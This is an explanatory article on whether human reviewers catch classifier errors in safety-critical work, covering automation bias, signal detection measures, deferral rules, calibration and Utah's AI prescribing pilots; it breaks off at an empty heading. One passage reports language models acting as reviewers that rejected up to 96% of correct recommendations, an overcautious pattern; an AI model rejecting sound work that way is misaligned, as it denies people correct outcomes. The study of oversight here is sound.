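# Whether human review of model predictions catches errors in safety-critical classification

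## What a human reviewer of a classifier is asked to do

In human review of model predictions, a person checks a classifier's output and changes it where it is wrong. The point in the system where this happens is the review stage. A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bleed or no bleed, same face or different face, or threat or no threat.

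Most classifiers produce a score for how strongly a case resembles one of the classes, and a threshold turns the score into a prediction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and assigns each scan a probability of haemorrhage. If a hospital sets the threshold at 0.5, the tool flags a scan that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.41. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 flags the second scan too, along with some scans of healthy patients. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the same trade-off for skin photographs, where a classifier set to find more cancers will typically also call more benign lesions cancerous. The trade-off is between sensitivity, the share of actual positives (such as real bleeds) that the classifier calls positive, and specificity, the share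 of actual negatives that it calls negative.

A classification is safety-critical when a mistake can kill someone or deprive them of their liberty. With the CT tool, a missed bleed can delay treatment and a false alarm can lead to a needless intervention. The two errors are seldom equally harmful, which affects how suspicious a reviewer should be.

### Reasons for putting a person after the model

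The simplest reason to have a person review a classifier's output is that classifiers make mistakes and the person might correct them. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud and begin taking their tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations, but people hope for this kind of improvement from review.

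Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks. For example, a model's estimate of the risk of an operation may depend on blood transfusions being available. If the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion, the estimate is wrong for that patient, even though it is reasonable for patients in general.

Other reasons for human review have less to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and being someone to hold responsible. People also often hope that review will build public trust, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer can fill several of these roles without catching any errors. Crootof and colleagues borrow the phrase "liability sponge" for a human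 who takes the blame for outcomes they had no real means of changing. Comparing error counts before and after review tests only the corrective role.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a reviewer needs in order to correct anything: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see when a change is needed, control over their own actions (which includes being able to stay attentive), and the intention to reduce the risk. Real arrangements can fail to meet the first condition. When the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its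 own institutions.

The second condition is awkward, as Sterz and colleagues also note. Developers often build a classifier because they expect it to outperform human experts, and those same experts then have to find its mistakes.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A reviewer either accepts or changes a prediction, and the prediction is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for 1,000 invented cases with two possible classes, where the classifier is right 90% of the time and the reviewer sees every prediction.

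| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 40 (wrong prediction accepted) | 60 (wrong prediction caught) | 100 |
| Classifier right | 855 (correct prediction accepted) | 45 (correct prediction overturned) | 900 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong predictions put before the reviewer that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. Here it is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
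- A wrong override is a change of a correct prediction into a wrong one. The wrong override rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- The residual error rate is the share of all cases still wrong after review. Here it is 40 accepted errors plus 45 new ones, out of 1,000, or 8.5%.

If the classifier's error rate is e, the catch rate k and the wrong override rate w, and every case goes to the reviewer, then

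residual error rate = e(1 − k) + (1 − e)w

A reviewer who corrects 60% of a classifier's mistakes but makes 5% of its correct predictions wrong lowers the error rate only from 10% to 8.5%. The new errors offset most of the corrections because the classifier makes nine times as many correct predictions as mistakes.

With more than two classes, a reviewer can reject a wrong prediction but replace it with another wrong answer, which does not count as a catch. The catch rate excludes wrong predictions that never reach the reviewer, though the residual error rate includes them. The residual error rate also counts a missed bleed and a needless scan as one error each, so it should be broken down by error type before anyone relies on it.

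### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself, and so to follow its wrong output or miss what it fails to flag. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over route planning and fault detection in airliner cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. They traced these errors to pilots using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves.

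Researchers distinguish between commission and omission errors. A radiologist makes a commission error by calling a healthy scan abnormal because the tool flagged it, when a careful look would have cleared it. Overlooking a bleed because the tool didn't flag the scan is an omission error. The difference matters when designing a review stage, because reviewers who see only flagged cases can't catch the classifier's misses.

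Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simulated-flight experiment that measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew that the aid could err and that their gauges were always accurate.

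The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without the aid. They also underrated the aid, believing it gave notice of events about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Underrating it evidently did not stop them from following it. The participants were students doing a simplified task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

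The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two explanations for why people follow incorrect advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they consider the system's judgement better than their own. Some deference is sensible, however. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) treats the classifier and the human as two detectors, each with its own ability to tell signal from noise. In that model, the human should be more willing to report a signal when the classifier raises an alert and less willing when it doesn't, because the classifier's output changes the odds that a signal is present.

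A low catch rate does not by itself establish automation bias, because the reviewer might have got those cases wrong unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, isolates the bias by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer, a measure it takes from an earlier review. This measure requires a record of the person's judgment before they saw the prediction.

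### Discrimination and criterion

A reviewer can catch more of a model's errors by getting better at telling wrong predictions from right ones, or by rejecting more predictions overall. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect errors in AI output.

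In signal detection theory, each prediction gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong predictions give more on average, but the amount varies, so the amounts for correct and wrong predictions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects any prediction above it. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the peaks.

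Both can be worked out from two observed rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer rejects (with two classes, this equals the catch rate). The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct predictions that they reject. The formulas, as Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer in the table, H is 0.60 and F is 0.05. The z-values are 0.253 and −1.645, which gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. A d′ of 0 would mean that the reviewer could not tell wrong predictions from right ones at all. The positive c means that this reviewer leans towards accepting.

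Now hold d′ at 1.90 and move only the line. The same 1,000 cases come out as follows.

| Reviewer's criterion | Wrong predictions caught (of 100) | Correct predictions overturned (of 900) | Cases still wrong (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.16 | 42 | 16 | 74 |
| c = 0.70 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| c = 0 | 83 | 154 | 171 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 900 | 900 |

The first row is the best this reviewer can do if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and it has the lowest catch rate of the four. In the third row, the reviewer catches twice as many errors but leaves the system less accurate than it would be with no review. That might still be the right choice where a missed bleed does many times more harm than a false alarm, but someone has to decide this and write the reviewer's instructions to match.

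The reviewer in the last row rejects every error but is useless. Wixted describes an equivalent memory test, in which a person with complete amnesia who answers "yes" to every face scores 100% if the test contains only faces they have seen before. The remedy is to include both correct and incorrect predictions and score the reviewer on both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious. A reviewer who rejects 99 of every 100 predictions without reading them has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.99 each, and so a d′ of 0. (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 make z infinite, so the formulas break down. The usual fix is to add half a case to the counts.)

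*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as reviewers. The models accepted or rejected recommendations, some with a planted error, and the study varied how much detail each recommendation included about how it had been checked. The models rejected at least 99% of the errors throughout. The model most affected by this detail also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when they included no account of checking, and 96% when the account was most elaborate. Its hit rate alone would not have revealed these false rejections.

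### Two standards of success

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives two standards by which human oversight may count as successful. The first requires the person and the model together to do better than the model alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person would unaided.

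The two standards, outperforming the model alone and outperforming the physician alone, conflict when the combined accuracy falls between the model's and the physician's. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, a model 95%, and the two together 90%. Review then meets the second standard but not the first. If the model's accuracy drops to 60% and the combined accuracy to 70%, review meets only the first. Schlicker and colleagues saw both patterns among physicians classifying heart sounds with AI support, who did worse than the AI when it was 90% reliable and worse than unaided physicians when it was less reliable.

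*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Its predecessor, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), calls a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both the person and the AI "human-AI synergy". Results varied a great deal between experiments, and the tasks included much more than checking classifiers, so neither average predicts how well a particular review stage will work.

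The first standard also gets harder to meet as classifiers improve. If a classifier is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer with the same rates as in the first table catches 12 errors and overturns 49 correct predictions. That leaves 57 cases wrong, compared with 20 for the classifier alone.

The standard that review has to meet depends on what would happen without it. If the model would otherwise act alone, review has to improve on the model's results. If clinicians would otherwise read the scans themselves, clinician and model together should at least match the clinicians alone. Testing against both standards requires measuring the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Studies often leave out the model alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* came with a result for the AI working alone.

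## Deciding where the reviewer sits and which predictions reach them

A reviewer who sees only alarms cannot catch the classifier's misses, so designers of a review stage must decide early which predictions go to a person. There are five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors that can reach a person | Errors that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A person confirms every prediction | All | None |
| A person checks only alarms | False alarms | Missed cases |
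| Model and person read each case separately, and an arbiter settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make |
| Only uncertain cases go to a person | Errors with middling scores | Confident errors |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | Errors in the sample, once they have taken effect | All other errors |

An invented example helps to compare them. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 100,000 cases, of which 1% are positive. It flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and misses 100. It clears 94,050 of the 99,000 negatives and raises false alarms on the other 4,950. In total it raises 5,850 alarms, of which about 15% are real, and clears 94,150 cases, of which about one in 940 is a missed positive.

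### Confirming every prediction

Only full review gives a person the chance to catch every error of either kind. But missed cases are rare among the cleared cases. A reviewer who spots 60% of them will find 60, and will read almost 1,600 cleared cases for each one found. If the same reviewer wrongly calls 1% of the correctly cleared cases positive, they also add about 940 false alarms.

These conditions also make omission errors more likely, because the reviewer works through hundreds of correctly cleared cases in a row and the classifier has marked the rare exception as clear too. Full review also saves no labour, although saving labour was often the reason for buying the classifier. Most of the other arrangements are meant to keep some of the benefit of full review with less reading.

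### Checking only the alarms

A reviewer who sees only alarms has 5,850 cases to read instead of 100,000. Suppose the reviewer removes 80% of the false alarms and wrongly overturns 5% of the true ones.

| | Classifier alone | After review of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4,950 | 990 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 145 |
| All errors | 5,050 | 1,135 |

The total number of errors falls by more than three quarters, but the number of missed cases rises by almost half. A person who checks only alarms can change a positive to a negative but not the reverse, so review can only lower sensitivity (here from 90% to 85.5%) or leave it unchanged.

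Review removed 3,960 false alarms but added 45 missed cases, or 88 fewer false alarms for each additional missed case. If a missed case does more than 88 times as much harm as a false alarm, review did more harm than good. That ratio is plausible when a missed case means an untreated bleed and a false alarm means a needless follow-up scan.

A designer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 95% and lowers specificity to 90%, producing 10,850 alarms. With the same rates of correction, the reviewer leaves 1,980 false alarms and about 98 missed cases, including 50 that the classifier never flagged and the rest that the reviewer overturned. The number of missed cases is roughly what it was before review, but the reviewer has nearly twice as much to read. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays as careful when fewer than one alarm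 in eleven is real.

### Using the model as an independent second reader

In one arrangement, the reviewer reads every case without seeing the model's prediction. If the reviewer and the model agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader makes the final decision. This suits fields where two people already read every case, such as breast screening in much of Europe, where the model can replace one of the two radiologists.

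Suppose the person has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96%, and that their errors are unrelated to the model's. The person and the model both miss the same 15 of the 1,000 positives and both raise false alarms on the same 198 negatives. The arbiter never sees these cases because the two agree on them. They disagree on 220 positives and 8,514 negatives. An arbiter who gets 90% of the disagreements right leaves another 22 missed cases and about 851 false alarms, for a total of 37 missed cases and about 1,049 false alarms.

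This arrangement produces about as many false alarms as checking only alarms and about a quarter as many missed cases. It requires 100,000 readings and 8,734 arbitrations.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the person's sensitivity is still 85% but they miss half of the cases that the model misses, 50 missed cases never reach the arbiter, and the final number of missed cases rises from 37 to 65. The person also has to read each case without seeing the model's answer, because otherwise some of the disagreements that would have sent a case to arbitration will never arise.

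A formula can replace the arbiter. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses one by Kerrigan and colleagues. For each class, it multiplies the classifier's probability by how often the person gives their chosen answer when that class is correct, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the classifier puts the probability of a positive at 0.30, and the person above calls the case positive. The products are 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 for positive and 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.028 for negative, so the combined probability of a positive is 0.90.

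This formula also relies on the two sets of errors being unrelated within each class. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and that the combined probabilities then become less and less reliable.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Under a deferral rule, the classifier decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of online content moderation, where a model removes obviously prohibited posts and moderators decide the ambiguous ones.

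The classic rule for when a classifier should abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machine reading of printed characters in the 1950s and returned to the problem in 1970. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty, d, to abstaining. If the classifier's most probable class has probability m, deciding has an expected penalty of 1 − m, the chance of being wrong. So the classifier should abstain whenever 1 − m is greater than d. With d = 0.05, it decides a case only if it is at least 95% sure.

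With two classes, this produces two thresholds. The classifier labels a case negative if its score is below d and positive if its score is above 1 − d, and a person reviews everything in between.

The thresholds shift when the two errors are not equally harmful. Let a missed case cost M, a false alarm cost F and a review cost R. For a case with a probability p of being positive, calling it negative has an expected cost of pM and calling it positive has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Review is the cheapest option when both exceed R, that is, when

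R/M < p < 1 − R/F

If we assign a loss of 100 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review, then a person should review every case with a probability of being positive between 0.005 and 0.5. That includes a scan with a 2% chance of showing a bleed, which a rule that gives both errors equal weight would clear automatically.

A curve shows the effect of moving the thresholds, with the share of cases the classifier decides on the horizontal axis and its error rate on those cases on the vertical axis. The table below divides 1,000 invented cases into three groups.

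| Classifier's confidence in its prediction | Cases | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 |
| 99% | 700 | 7 |

If the classifier handles all 1,000 cases, its error rate is 6.7%. If the 100 least certain cases go to a person, the error rate among the other 900 is 3%. Sending the next 200 lowers the rate among the remaining 700 to 1%. If an error is considered 20 times as bad as a review, under Chow's rule the classifier keeps those 700.

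The first 100 reviews cover 40 errors, the next 200 cover 20, and the last 700 would cover only 7. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives a general formula for the value of a review when the goal is to get as many cases right as possible. For a case with score p, the value is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. A team with time for a fixed number of reviews should therefore review the cases closest to 0.5.

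Their simulations show how much the spread of scores matters. They drew 10,000 scores from two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each trial 100 times. With a fifth of cases reviewed, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93. (F1 combines the share of real positives the system finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.) For scores from their company's record-matching system, they calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed.

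The second figure is somewhat doubtful because Muric and Minton had no true answers for those records. They calculated the F1 from the scores themselves, assuming the scores were accurate, so a classifier that was often confidently wrong would have produced the same excellent result. The exercise shows only that the procedure runs on real output, which is how they describe it.

### Confident errors and poor calibration

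A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are positive. Chow's rule depends on calibration because it treats the score as the true probability.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors. In the table, 7 of the 67 wrong predictions are in the 99% group, and no reviewer sees them, so a better or more attentive reviewer would not help. For example, if an unusual bleed gets a score of 0.01, the scan is not sent for review because the score is so low.

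With good calibration, confident errors are at least few, and the designer knows roughly how many to expect. If calibration is poor, there could be many more. Suppose the group with 99% confidence contains 35 errors instead of 7. The rule still sends the same 300 cases to review. The error rate among the rest is now 5%, though the scores still imply 1%, and the reviewers see 60 of 95 errors instead of the 60 of 67 the designer expected. The reviewers' work would not reveal this, because all the extra errors are in cases they don't review.

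Calibration matters less for choosing cases if the number of reviews is fixed. *Auditing the Judge*, by Gulati and Wunder (2026), points out that a team with time for, say, 50 reviews a day just takes the 50 least certain cases. If the classifier overstates its confidence everywhere but still ranks its predictions in the same order, the team reviews the same 50. Bad ranking, where some wrong predictions look safer than right ones, does damage in either case. And the team still can't use the scores to say how many errors it has left behind. For that it needs cases with known answers, and then this identity:

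error rate among unreviewed cases = e × (1 − q) / (1 − b)

Here e is the classifier's overall error rate, q is the share of its errors that go to review and b is the share of all cases that go to review. Sending the 100 least certain cases in the table to review gives 6.7% × (1 − 40/67) / 0.9, which is the 3% found above.

Gulati and Wunder also found that AUROC, a common summary of ranking quality, can mislead. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which amounts to an average over every possible amount of review, from none to everything. They scored a language model's answers to maths problems in two ways, using the model's own verdict on each answer and using a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In one setting, the AUROC comparison did not establish a difference between the two, but when only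 5% of answers could go to review, the trained classifier found an extra 9.3 percentage points of the errors. Across all six settings, the gain at 5% ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. Maths answers differ greatly from CT scans, but the identity and the point about AUROC are arithmetic and hold for any classifier. A designer who expects to review 5% of cases should test the score at 5%.

### Learning to defer

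Chow's rule considers only how sure the classifier is. It gives every review the same cost, even though some uncertain cases are just as hard for a person. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how likely the person is to be right on the case at hand. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule, as Nalisnick and colleagues state it, is to defer when

P(person is right on this case) > P(the classifier's most probable class on this case)

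Either rule can send a reviewer a case that the other leaves with the classifier. Suppose a classifier is 60% sure about a blurred scan, and radiologists get such scans right 55% of the time. Chow's rule with d = 0.05 would send the scan to a radiologist, and learning to defer would leave it with the classifier. Now suppose the classifier is 96% sure about a scan of a patient with a metal implant. It is known to do poorly on such scans, and radiologists read them correctly 99% of the time. Learning to defer would send this scan to a radiologist, and Chow's rule would not.

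In principle, this can catch some confident errors. But for the rule to learn where the person is better, developers have to collect cases with both the true class and the person's answer. They use these to train a system that can either name a class or defer. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with a training objective that leads to the best rule, given enough data.

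The established methods can need an impractical amount of data. In the comparison by Bary and colleagues, they used 8,000 labelled images per expert for a set of skin lesions and 50,000 for a set of everyday objects. Developers also have to retrain the system when the experts change. A hospital department with a changing rota would struggle to provide the labels or the retraining.

Bary and colleagues propose a method that needs no such training. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible classes with a guarantee, under certain assumptions, on how often the set includes the true one. If the set contains only one class, the classifier's prediction stands. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those classes apart. The method needed 840 labels per expert for the skin lesions and 1,500 for the everyday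 objects. On the skin lesions, it was more accurate than every established method for two of the three classifiers tested, although the nine experts in that test were simulated. The method doesn't solve the original problem, because a case still gets no review when the set contains a single, wrong class.

The deeper problem is that the deferral rule may lack information the reviewer has. In the earlier example of a patient who will refuse a blood transfusion, neither the model nor the rule has the physician's information. The rule's inputs show an ordinary patient and a confident estimate, so it does not send the case to anyone.

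Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. A deferral rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the person judges better and which the model does. This calibration gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and becomes impossible when that expertise depends on information the system cannot observe. A partial remedy is to let clinicians call up any case themselves, including those the rule does not send them.

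The estimate of the person's accuracy also has to match the conditions of review. If developers measure how well radiologists read scans without the classifier's answer, but the review screen shows it, the rule is using an estimate measured under the wrong conditions.

### The residual error rate when only some cases go to review

The formula in the previous section assumed that every case goes to the reviewer. For partial review it becomes

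residual error rate = e(1 − qc) + (1 − e)ro

where

- e is the classifier's error rate
- q is the share of its errors that go to review
- c is the catch rate
- r is the share of its correct predictions that go to review
- o is the wrong override rate among those.

The first term covers the classifier's errors that remain because nobody reviewed them or the reviewer accepted them. The second covers the errors the reviewer introduces.

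Take a classifier that is wrong 2% of the time and a deferral rule that sends 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct predictions to a person. That person catches 70% of the errors they see and overturns 2% of the correct predictions. Then

0.02 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0116 + 0.00196 ≈ 1.36%

In 100,000 cases, the classifier makes 2,000 errors. The reviewer never sees 800 of these, accepts 360 and corrects 840. The reviewer also changes 196 correct predictions to wrong ones, which leaves 1,356 errors. Reviewing 11% of the cases therefore reduces the number of errors by about a third.

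Some published methods for setting thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. Muric and Minton describe their reviewer as someone "whom we assume to be perfect" and list this assumption among their limitations. They wanted to isolate the effect of the thresholds, the scores and the amount of review, and they leave imperfect reviewers to future work. That is fair for a theoretical study, but the assumption makes a large difference to anyone who uses the results to plan a review stage. The table shows the example reworked with c = 1, then with a reviewer who also never overturns a correct prediction. The classifier alone has an error rate of 2%.

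| | c = 0.7, o = 0.02 | c = 1, o = 0.02 | c = 1, o = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of errors and 10% of correct predictions go to review | 1.36% | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| Everything goes to review | 2.56% | 1.96% | 0% |

In the top row, setting c to 1 leaves out the 360 errors per 100,000 cases that the reviewer sees and accepts. Assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes at all gives an error rate of 0.80%, which would mean that review removes 60% of the errors instead of 32%. That 0.80% is also the lowest error rate possible under this deferral rule, because 800 errors per 100,000 cases never go to review.

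The bottom row matters more for choosing thresholds. With a perfect reviewer, more review never raises the error rate, so cost is the only reason to limit it. With the realistic reviewer, reviewing everything raises the error rate to 2.56%, which is worse than no review, because wrong overrides outnumber caught errors.

There is a simple break-even point. If the classifier is wrong on a share g of some group of cases, reviewing the group corrects gc of them and spoils (1 − g)o. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

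g > o / (c + o)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is a 0.02/0.72, or about 2.8%, chance that the prediction is wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, sending this reviewer a case does more harm than good when the classifier is justifiably more than about 97% sure. If missed cases are far worse than false alarms, the calculation has to weight errors by their harm instead of counting them equally, and the break-even point for cleared cases can be much lower.

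Like the simpler version, the formula needs to be worked out separately for missed cases and false alarms. In the example of alarm-only review, 4,950 of the classifier's 5,050 errors go to the reviewer, so q is 98% overall, but q for missed cases is zero.

The other is that c and o may depend on which cases the rule sends to the reviewer. Deferral sends mostly hard cases, so a catch rate measured on an ordinary mix may overstate how many errors the reviewer will catch.

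### Checking a sample afterwards

Some systems let the classifier's predictions take effect and have a person check a random sample later. If the sample is 10% of cases, the reviewer sees on average 10% of the errors. Correcting an error at that point helps the person affected only if the harm develops slowly enough to be undone. A late check might help a patient who was prescribed the wrong skin cream, but probably not one with an untreated bleed.

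A random sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the system is wrong. It includes confident errors in proportion to their number, as well as cases that raised no alarm, so it can reveal problems that deferral and alarm-only review miss. It makes sense to combine sampling with either method.

However, measuring rare errors requires very large samples. In the 100,000-case example, about one in 940 cleared cases is a missed positive. A random sample of 1,000 cleared cases will contain one missed positive on average, and has about a 35% chance of containing none. If the sample does contain one, the reviewer still has to notice it. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is therefore very weak evidence about whether the classifier misses 100 positives or 200.

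### Loosening review in stages: Utah's acne pilot

A system can also move from one review arrangement to another as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review.

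The case concerns the choice of a treatment more than classification, although the app does produce an acne severity score from images of the patient's face, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The system then chooses among preapproved topical treatments, and severe cases go to a doctor. Two good dermatologists might choose different creams for the same face, so it is harder to say what counts as a wrong prediction than it is with a bleed. The stakes are also lower than in most of the settings discussed here, but the way the review loosens is still instructive.

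ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the fullest account of the stages, based on the company's own post:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
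| 3 | After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

Accounts differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one physician approves prescriptions in the first stage, with daily reviews in the second and reviews of a weekly sample in the third.

In the first stage, a physician can stop any wrong prescription in time. But the company describes review only of prescriptions, so a physician might not see the case of a patient whom the system wrongly turned away, just as a reviewer who sees only alarms does not see missed cases. In the second stage, the same errors reach a physician, but up to a week after the patient has the prescription. In the third stage, most errors reach a physician only if the patient has a side effect or the system passes the case on. Patients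 also have weekly check-ins, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports the company's medical adviser as saying that those who do not get the results they want move up to a clinician. A clinician may therefore learn that a treatment has not worked.

To move to the next stage, the company must obtain the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These two targets are weaker than they sound. A physician who would have chosen a different treatment may still approve the one on the screen, so agreement measures what physicians will accept, and automation bias can raise it. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the 95% target isn't especially demanding. A system that seriously harmed one patient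 in 100 on average would have a 37% chance of treating its first 100 patients without a serious adverse event.

Utah's agreement with the company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) grants relief from certain rules but states that it is not an endorsement. It requires the company to follow its safety protocol and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

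An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, sets its first threshold by drug class instead. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class, and about 10% at random after that. This is a sensible precaution, because a good record on one kind of drug is poor evidence about another. A single count of 100 acne patients offers no such protection if it includes only a few patients from some group, such as those with darker skin.

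The Doctronic pilot has also moved slowly, which is to its credit. About three months in, a practitioner was still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the medical risk of each reported disagreement between its system and the clinicians, and put none above "minor-to-moderate". Those ratings are a useful addition to an agreement rate, because a system can agree with physicians 95% of the time and still be dangerous in the other 5%.

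## Estimating how many wrong predictions reviewers will catch

The examples so far assumed that reviewers catch 60% or 70% of the wrong predictions they see. Experiments with doctors suggest this is optimistic. Researchers gave doctors a machine's output, made sure some of it was wrong, and counted how often the doctors still reached the right answer. In the experiments below, doctors were right on average in about 20% to 65% of the cases where the machine was wrong.

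A low catch rate may only mean that the cases are hard, so a catch rate means little unless we also know how well the same people classify the same cases without the model. Many experiments don't measure this baseline. They also show reviewers a far higher proportion of wrong predictions than a deployed classifier would produce.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides an influential estimate. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides what happens to the patient next. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

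| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Radiologists in that group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily led towards a category that was too serious.

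The main weakness is that no radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions. The middle column can't serve as that baseline, because a correct suggestion helps radiologists who would have been wrong alone. Unaided accuracy probably lies between the two columns, but for the inexperienced group they are 60 percentage points apart.

BI-RADS also has more than two categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The radiologists may therefore have rejected wrong suggestions more often than the catch rates imply. Some of the mistakes would also matter little in practice, such as confusing categories 4 and 5, which both normally lead to a biopsy.

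### Missed cancers and false alarms

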